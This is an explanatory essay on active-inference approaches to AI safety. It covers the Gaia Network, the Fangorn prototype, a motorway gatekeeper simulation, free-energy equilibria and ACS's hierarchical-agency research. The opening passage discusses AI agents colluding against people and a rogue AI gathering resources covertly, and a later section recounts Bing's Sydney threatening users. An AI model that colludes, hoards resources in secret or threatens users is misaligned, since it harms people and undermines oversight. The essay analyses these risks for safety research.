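Kaufmann and Leventov worry that Gaia agents might collude against people, as AI systems in OAA also might. They believe that good design could almost rule this out, and cite Eric Drexler's six principles for preventing collusion, but they say that these still need formal proofs. The risk that developers will turn agents into general AI is greater in Gaia than in OAA, because an open market for better agents puts pressure on them to do so. General AI might then defeat the protections against collusion. Kaufmann and Leventov leave open whether general AIs should be allowed to join. They also hope that a rogue AI would find it harder to gather resources in secret if much of the economy ran through a transparent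 network, though this benefit would come only after very wide adoption.

### Two agents looking for food

The earliest relevant experiment, in Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor's *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (2021), predates the Gaia Network proposal. The paper simulated two active inference agents on a ring of 60 cells. Each agent had to work out where it was and reach food. One food source was a shared target, and each agent also had a private one. One agent had a sharp sense of smell and the other a very poor one.

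The experiment varied two abilities. "Theory of mind" let the weak agent infer its own position from its partner's movements, and "goal alignment" made both agents ignore their private targets. Each of the four combinations ran 180 times.

| Design | Weak agent | Pair as a system |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ability | Slow to settle on a target | Poor |
| Theory of mind only | Faster | No apparent improvement |
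| Goal alignment only | Slower than with theory of mind | Better |
| Both | Clear improvement | Best |

The weak agent's gain supports the basic idea of the Gaia Network, that a badly informed node can learn from a well-informed one. Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that an agent can rely too much on its partner, so that one badly informed agent follows another. The gain from goal alignment is less informative, because they switched off the private targets by hand and then scored the system by how close its agents came to the food.

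The second row fits poorly with Leventov's view that goals need no separate attention once agents share good models. Better inference helped the weak agent, but it didn't help the pair until both agents also had the same goal. Results from two agents on a ring are weak evidence for or against his view.

### Fangorn

In the first half of 2023 the company Digital Gaia built Fangorn, a prototype in which each Gaia agent handled one plot of land. Its main partner was Savimbo, which manages community-led farming and conservation projects in Colombia. The developers used GPT-4 to turn papers, field reports and expert knowledge into a probabilistic program. The program combined the projects' own reports with public satellite data to assess each project's past and likely future performance. The agents also exchanged estimates with one another. Investors, donors and buyers of credits could use the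 assessments to decide what to fund.

Kaufmann and Leventov report that pilot users kept asking for a production version, which they lacked the money to build. They did not compare Fangorn's forecasts with later measurements. They also left the economics and the trust models unfinished, reasoning that a small, controlled pilot could do without them. That is reasonable for a pilot, but even this first application would need trust models as soon as it opened to strangers, because people who report on projects whose credits they hope to sell have a reason to exaggerate.

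### The driving simulation

In February 2024 Walters joined a project with Kaufmann and Leventov on how a shared causal world model could make AI systems safer. A year later Walters and colleagues published a simulation of gatekeepers on a motorway. A gatekeeper forecasts where a car's current behaviour will lead and steps in when the risk looks too high. The program that drives the car has no access to the gatekeeper's preference prior, which should make the prior harder to game.

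The gatekeeper scores a plan by its Cumulative Risk Exposure:

G_Σ(t) = Σ_k γ^k G(t+k), where G = E ± H/β

Here k counts steps into the future, up to a fixed horizon, and γ discounts the later ones. E measures how badly the predicted outcomes fit the preference prior. H is the information the agent expects to gain, and a larger β makes it matter less. With a minus sign, G is a weighted form of expected free energy and rewards exploration. With a plus sign, G penalises exploration, which Walters and colleagues think may be better where safety is critical and surprises are unwelcome.

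The road had 24 vehicles. Twelve were background traffic prone to changing lanes. The other 12 could drive in a "Hotshot" style, which allows tailgating and aggressive lane changes, or in a "Defensive" style. Gatekeepers controlled 4 of these 12 cars in one configuration and all 12 in another. In two baselines without gatekeepers, all 12 cars drove in the same style, Hotshot in one and Defensive in the other. Each configuration was run 1,200 times for up to 80 steps.

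Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, ten steps ahead. It added up the expected loss and averaged the total with those of neighbouring gatekeepers. Crashes, driving too close to other cars and straying from the target speed all raised the loss. If the average rose above 2.2, the gatekeeper switched its car to Defensive. If the average later fell below 1.8, the gatekeeper switched the car back to Hotshot.

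The Hotshot baseline did better on speed than the Defensive one, but it had many more crashes and a higher average loss. With gatekeepers on all 12 cars, the fleet matched the Hotshots on speed during the first half of the run and came close to the Defensive cars on careful driving. Around step 25, its loss was well below both baselines. Its crash record matched the Defensive baseline's for the first half but was worse after that. With only 4 gatekeepers, crashes were slightly but measurably rarer than in the Hotshot baseline. For most of the run, between 10% and 40% of the cars were in Defensive mode.

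The experiment didn't test the part of the formula that distinguishes active inference, or the claim that the method handles an uncertain world model. Walters and colleagues dropped H because the gatekeepers could observe the full state of the road and they assumed that the loss function was correct. That left the sum of γ^k E[L], where E[L] is the expected loss at each step. As they point out, this is the same as time-discounted expected utility, a standard score in decision theory and reinforcement learning. The score doesn't include how much the gatekeeper would learn from a plan, and any planner that minimised expected loss over the same simulated futures would have ranked the plans identically. Walters and colleagues expect the full formula to be useful in later experiments where gatekeepers can't see everything.

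The simulation shows that looking ahead and switching styles can beat sticking to either style, at least for part of the run. A third baseline, in which cars switched to Defensive at random for the same share of the time, would have shown how much the gatekeepers' timing mattered. The study also did not test the Gaia Network, since neighbouring gatekeepers pooled their risk scores but no agent earned credit for its knowledge or had to deal with false reports.

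### Critics and replies

Some readers of the 2023 proposal couldn't see who would use the network. One commenter had tried to read everything it linked to and still couldn't think of a case where someone building an AI tool faced a cost that Gaia would remove. Kaufmann and Leventov gave Fangorn's users as an example. Farmers who restore land struggle to raise money because donors and credit buyers can't verify the results, and closed measurement systems don't give these funders reasons they can check. Their second example was a nutrition app that wants to sell its data to hedge funds without negotiating with each one, though they admitted that this sounded just like an existing service.

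Fangorn does supply a real user, but it makes a weaker case for a network. The authors say the first farmers would benefit from day one through models drawn from published research. A single company could also provide those models. In another reply, they concede that joining a nearly empty network would bring little or no advantage, and suggest that start-ups build separate applications first and agree on a shared protocol once they have something worth exchanging.

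In a later discussion, another commenter doubted that the project would ever get beyond a few niche users. The commenter argued that it would require scientists, companies and the public to change how they work, and that most scientists barely know Bayesian methods. Leventov agreed that the chances of success were low, but said that OAA was even more demanding and that neither plan was feasible unless AI did most of the technical work.

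That condition is much easier to meet now. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. But AI makes false models easier to build as well as good ones, which makes the missing trust models even more important.

### Since the proposal

Kaufmann and Leventov promised a "complete paper" covering the economics, private inference and a fuller argument for convergence. It does not seem to have appeared, and in 2025 Walters and colleagues still cited two forum posts for the design.

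Some of the work moved to Gaia Lab, a decentralised research group that included Walters and a co-author, Thomas Kopinski. In March 2025, on a wiki for German research groups, the lab described its aim as safe artificial general intelligence, built with active inference and distributed AI (ErUM-Data-Hub, *GAIA Lab*). By July, it described the aim as a safe global network of world models "asymptotically approaching a general intelligence", with a protocol that would let people vet the models (ErUM-Data-Hub, *Gaia Lab*). In 2023, Kaufmann and Leventov had listed pressure toward general intelligence among the Gaia Network's risks. Neither Kaufmann nor the lab appears to have published another test since the driving simulation.

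## ACS and agents made of agents

The most ambitious project at ACS concerns agents made of other agents, whereas the Gaia Network would link agents side by side, each modeling its own part of the world. A company consists of departments, which consist of people, and it can be useful to think of all three as having goals. Game theory describes interactions on one level, between two people, two companies or two countries. Kulveit told Filan that nothing comparable exists for "vertical" interactions, between a superagent such as a company and subagents such as its employees.

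### What the mathematics should describe

Kulveit takes the definition of an agent from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can predict what a system will do from its physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and desires we attribute to it. Dennett called the last the intentional stance. For Kulveit, a system is an agent if a description of it in terms of beliefs and desires is short and works well. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" replaces a very long physical description. By this test, a corporation or an ant colony is usually an agent, and a random crowd usually isn't.

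The test depends on what is convenient for the person describing the system, so it doesn't give a sharp line between a superagent and a group of agents who happen to be together. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the AI model Claude, admits that he has no satisfactory answer to that. He does have a list of what a good theory would need:

- The superagent and its subagents are the same type of mathematical object, so the theory works equally well one level up or down. Kulveit calls this "scale-free".
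- These objects have something like beliefs and goals, which can differ between levels.
- One level can have goals about another. A company may want its employees to be more loyal, for example.
- The theory can express conflict between levels, including cases where the superagent gains agency at its subagents' expense.

Ideally, it would also let researchers write down what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents.

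Kulveit's main example of a vertical relation gone wrong is a cult. Suppose we measure conflict between a group and a member by how differently they rank outcomes. An ordinary company has some conflict by this measure, since employees want higher pay and the company wants lower costs. A successful cult has none, because its members have come to want what the cult wants. They approve of what they are doing, and none expects to gain by leaving. But Kulveit thinks they have lost some of their agency to the group and behave like slightly more robotic people carrying out a strategy that benefits it. A utility function doesn't capture this loss because it represents what someone wants now, but not how they came to want it or what else they can still do.

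A family that works well, by contrast, enables its members to do more. Agency can also shift from a superagent to its parts until the superagent falls apart. Kulveit would like both the superagent and its parts to be more empowered, but how to measure that is part of the problem.

### Where existing theories fall short

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences, for instance by voting. Kulveit thinks it handles the upward direction reasonably well. But a vote produces a decision or a contract, which is a different type of object from the voters, so one can't apply the theory again to the result. The theory also has no easy way to express what the company wants from its employees.

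Cartesian frames, a formalism by Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are a flexible way to divide the world into an agent and its environment. They represent what an agent can do, but not what it believes or wants. Kulveit once hoped that someone would extend them to cover goals, and as far as he knows nobody has.

Kulveit thinks markets come closest, because traders set the price and the price changes what traders do. Some models of a single reasoner already work like this. In one that Filan brought up, many tiny agents bid for control of the reasoner's next action and are paid according to the reward it earns. Kulveit objects that bidding captures too little of how subagents interact. Real subagents also talk, advise and sabotage, and letting traders make even a few private deals changes how a market behaves. A market may also drive out traders with little computing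 power, which would make it a poor model for the weaker parts of a person or a society. Filan pointed out that the bidding model deals with this by giving every agent a regular income, so that even an unlucky one can eventually bid again.

Kulveit is more hopeful about the mathematics of active inference because it expresses everything, including goals, as roughly one type of thing, beliefs. In the versions closest to neuroscience, influence also runs both up and down a hierarchy. A company's wish for loyalty might then be modeled as a preference prior over its employees' beliefs.

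This meets the first requirement almost automatically, which is a reason for caution. If any system that persists minimises free energy, then a cult and a happy family both do, and researchers still have to explain how they differ. They also have to work out how a company's beliefs depend on those of its employees. In 2024 Kulveit told Filan, "I would not claim we are there yet".

### Free-energy equilibria

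The nearest formal result is in *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper with eight authors, including Kulveit. It takes the kind of single-agent model introduced in *Path Divergence Objective* (Gavenčiak, Hyland and colleagues, 2024) and extends it to several agents. David Hyland restated the theory in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), and the formulas here follow that version.

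Each agent i picks a policy π_i, a rule for acting on what it has observed, that makes this quantity small:

G_i(π_i) = D_KL[Q_i(h; π_i) ‖ P̃_i(h)] − E_Q[ln Q_i(h; π_i⁰)]

Here h is a complete history of the game, and Q_i is the agent's forecast of which histories its policy will lead to. P̃_i is its preference prior, proportional to e^(β_i U_i(h)), where U_i is its utility. The policy π_i⁰ is the agent's habit, what it would do without further thought. The formula is easier to read when rearranged:

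G_i(π_i) = −β_i E_Q[U_i(h)] + D_KL[Q_i(h; π_i) ‖ Q_i(h; π_i⁰)] + constant

The agent balances high utility against a penalty for departing from habit. If β_i is zero, the agent follows the habit, and as β_i grows, it comes closer to the perfectly rational player of standard game theory.

A set of policies is a free-energy equilibrium if no agent can lower its G by changing only its own policy. This is Nash equilibrium with G in place of utility, and Hyland proves that these equilibria approach Nash equilibria as every β_i goes to infinity. A second version lets the agents coordinate through a shared random signal, and its equilibria approach coarse correlated equilibria in the same limit. The proofs assume that all agents know the rules and one another's utilities and policies, and that the agents' models of the world stay fixed.

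In a game with a single move, an equilibrium policy has a simple form:

π_i(a) ∝ π_i⁰(a) · e^(β_i u_i(a))

where u_i(a) is the utility the agent expects from action a, given how the others play.

In a simple example, two colleagues each decide whether to help the other with a report. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so each gets 2 if both help and nothing if neither does. Because helping leaves the helper worse off by 1 whatever the other does, the equilibrium odds of helping are the habitual odds multiplied by e^(−β). The table gives the chance that each colleague helps, with the same β for both. The last column shows what would happen if they instead chose their policies to minimise the sum of their objectives.

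| β | Equilibrium, habit of helping half the time | Average payoff in that equilibrium | Equilibrium, habit of helping 90% of the time | Joint minimisation, habit of helping half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.31 | over 0.99 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this game, the colleagues do worse as they become more rational. Kulveit had told Filan he wanted more research on how an equilibrium shifts when its players become smarter. The gap between the equilibrium and the last column measures how much the colleagues lose by each minimising alone rather than jointly. Hyland et al. propose using this comparison to study cooperation.

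Other researchers find similar gaps. In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) studied active inference agents in games and found that the group's expected free energy is not necessarily minimised. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) warns that a society could settle into a free-energy equilibrium in which a few agents control the rest and leave them worse off.

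Hyland shows that for one-move games the concept is equivalent to a version of quantal response equilibrium that includes habits. Quantal response equilibrium is an existing model of players who don't always choose the best action. Active inference's contributions, such as hidden states and the value of gathering information, matter in games that unfold over time. Hyland has not proved that an equilibrium always exists in those games.

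### Still only one level

All the players in these games are on the same level. One could add the colleagues' employer as a third player, and the full theory would let it have preferences about how the other two behave, but it would still be a separate agent. A real company's beliefs and actions come from those of its employees, and nothing in the equations represents that.

The formula also fails to exclude the cult, because it takes a colleague's habit of helping as given, whether the habit came from a loving family or a guru. At β = 1, a colleague with a strong habit of helping does so 77% of the time, even though it leaves them worse off.

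Another chapter of Hyland's thesis gets a little closer to influence from above, though it doesn't use free energy. In it, an adviser steers a student's choice of degree purely by directing the student's attention. The student scores medicine at 80 for salary and 10 for ease, and computer science at 50 and 20. With equal attention to both criteria, medicine wins by 45 to 35. If the adviser keeps talking about difficulty until ease gets 80% of the student's attention, computer science wins by 26 to 24, even though the student's values and beliefs about the degrees haven't changed. A group might influence its members this way, but the adviser and student are still two separate agents. Hyland leaves the question of how interacting subagents could form a superagent to future work.

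### Whose wishes should an AI follow?

Kulveit's argument that this matters for alignment starts with conflicting wishes. His example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, which threatened some users and told a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Most people saw a blatant failure of alignment, and Kulveit doesn't dispute that. But he notes that Microsoft had told the model to be engaging and helpful, and that a journalist presumably wants a juicy interview. The journalist didn't leave his wife, and his story became famous, so Sydney arguably served one of his wishes, even though it didn't serve those of Microsoft's public relations department.

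One can excuse almost any behaviour this way, since it will usually satisfy somebody's wish on some reading. Kulveit's point is that an AI given fifteen conflicting wishes and no rule for settling them will combine them somehow, and the result will count as "aligned" with something. Still, Sydney is a weak argument for new mathematics, because a plain rule that the company's instructions outrank the user's would have prevented much of its behaviour.

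Conflicts within one person are harder to resolve, because there is no boss to appeal to. Kulveit wants to reduce the risks from AI, but also to drink good tea and spend time with his partner. One desire could suppress the rest, the person could outgrow some and delete them, or all the desires could come to "trust the whole". An AI that learns from people inherits such conflicts, and small differences in how it settles them may grow as it becomes more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky once proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on an extrapolated version of what humanity wants. Kulveit asked what the equations for this are, and Filan agreed that there aren't any.

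Kulveit also doubts that researchers can leave the problem to AI assistants of roughly human ability. Such assistants may represent some of a person's wishes more easily than others, and he doesn't expect the balance between a person's desires to stay the same when their abilities are amplified in several steps.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit's other concern is superagents that already exist, such as corporations and states. They think using human brains, with help from spreadsheets and other software. He sees no reason why they couldn't gradually move more of this thinking to AI and still be agents. These institutions now treat people fairly well partly because they need them. If that changes, people will lose their bargaining power and, by default, the good treatment.

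Kulveit compares this to countries rich in oil or diamonds, which tend to be less democratic because the state depends less on its citizens. Filan replied that Norway and Australia are both rich in resources and democratic. Kulveit thinks the order matters, since a country that has decent institutions before it strikes oil may keep them. He expects a correlation, with exceptions. If he is right about the order, that is a reason to build protections before institutions hand over much of their work.

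In 2025 Kulveit, Ammann, David Duvenaud and three others took up this concern in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and states through gradual AI progress, without any sudden takeover. The argument is about incentives and doesn't depend on active inference or a theory of hierarchical agency, though such a theory might help to specify what a state should still owe citizens it no longer needs.

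### Doubts about the project

One reader of *Hierarchical Agency* asked whether the main question was just whether the agents at the top of the hierarchy are aligned. Kulveit replied that an agent's position in the hierarchy has nothing to do with its power. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society is a superagent, but it has little power. He expects the first artificial general intelligence to be composite in the way a human mind is, so questions about hierarchical agency would arise even for a single AI.

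The same reader worried that people in alignment rely too much on formal mathematics, whereas economists and psychologists use equations for parts of a complex system and combine many tools to understand the whole. Kulveit answered that this problem is different, because a mathematical specification of how values may change should hold up better as an AI becomes more intelligent. That is a good reason to want such a theory, though it doesn't make one more likely to exist.

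A reviewer on the Alignment Forum agreed that it is important to know when a system of agents counts as a single agent, but was "not entirely sold" on the hierarchical frame. The reviewer suggested that if people can be treated as single agents, alignment researchers may not need to worry about people's inner conflicts. The reviewer also sketched a toy model in which a decision shows intent if some belief and some utility function make it the one best choice. The same definition applies to any group, by treating the members' decisions as one joint decision.

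For example, two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both choose to flip. Each flip can show intent on its own, because a player who expects the other to outguess any fixed choice does best by being random. The pair's joint decision can't show intent, because at least one pair of fixed choices must be at least as good. Two flips produce each of the four outcomes a quarter of the time, so their value is the average of the four fixed pairs. If both players make a fixed choice instead, they show intent as a pair as well.

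The model covers a good part of Kulveit's list in a few lines, since it treats individuals and groups as the same type of thing and gives each of them beliefs and goals. But a cult and a family could both pass the test at the individual and group levels. The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic and thought a full version would first need a better theory of single agents.

### Later attempts

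Richard Ngo, who has written about "coalitional agency", prefers "coalitional" to "hierarchical". A theory with three layers that do different jobs is hierarchical but not scale-free. Coalitions usually contain smaller coalitions, just as an alliance contains countries, which contain provinces. The disagreement is mostly about the name, since Kulveit also wants a scale-free theory.

Hallgren (2026), in *A Graph-Theoretic and Active Inference Formulation of the Viable System Model*, starts from the work of Stafford Beer, a management theorist who described what any organisation needs in order to survive. Beer's model has five functions, and Hallgren gives each a role in active inference:

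1. Operating teams each minimise their own free energy.
2. Coordination, such as a shared calendar, penalises teams for disagreeing about things that affect them both.
3. Management receives short reports from the teams and sets their priors.
4. Strategy looks outwards and revises the organisation's model of the world.
5. Identity fixes the deepest priors and preferences, including what the organisation refuses to do.

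Beer's model is recursive, so a team can itself have the same five functions. Unlike free-energy equilibria, this version has vertical relations, with targets going down and errors coming back up. Hallgren also simulated two teams that respond to each other's work three weeks late and slightly overcorrect. Their swings grew 2.7-fold when they reacted to the raw signals, and died down when they followed a smoothed shared schedule. The simulation illustrates well why coordination helps, but ordinary control theory explains the result.

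Hallgren acknowledges being unsure about some of the equations and sets aside how to identify the basic agents. Management that sets its teams' priors is doing roughly what a cult does to its members, and the model also has no measure of when this becomes harmful, which is what Kulveit most wants to know.

### What ACS has worked on since

Kulveit described the theory of hierarchical agency to Filan as a moonshot, and the group spent much of its time on easier problems. One was the behaviour of agents with limited rationality, which led to the two 2024 workshop papers. Another was experiments in which language models negotiate or combine their preferences. In one setup, models haggle over a car, and the buyer's model shouldn't obey the seller's model when it insists that the deal is too good to miss. ACS built a software framework called InterLab to run such experiments at scale. The experiments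 require only ordinary paid access to the models, so a small academic group can run them. Kulveit's reason for running them is that in a system with many interacting parts, the pattern of interactions can matter more than the details of each part.

ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists five by Jan Kulveit. The latest is the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, and none contains a mathematical theory of superagents and subagents. MATS, a research training programme, still describes his work as including "mathematical theories of cooperation and kindness across scales". *Hierarchical Agency* ends with "To be continued" before Kulveit introduces the formal concepts.
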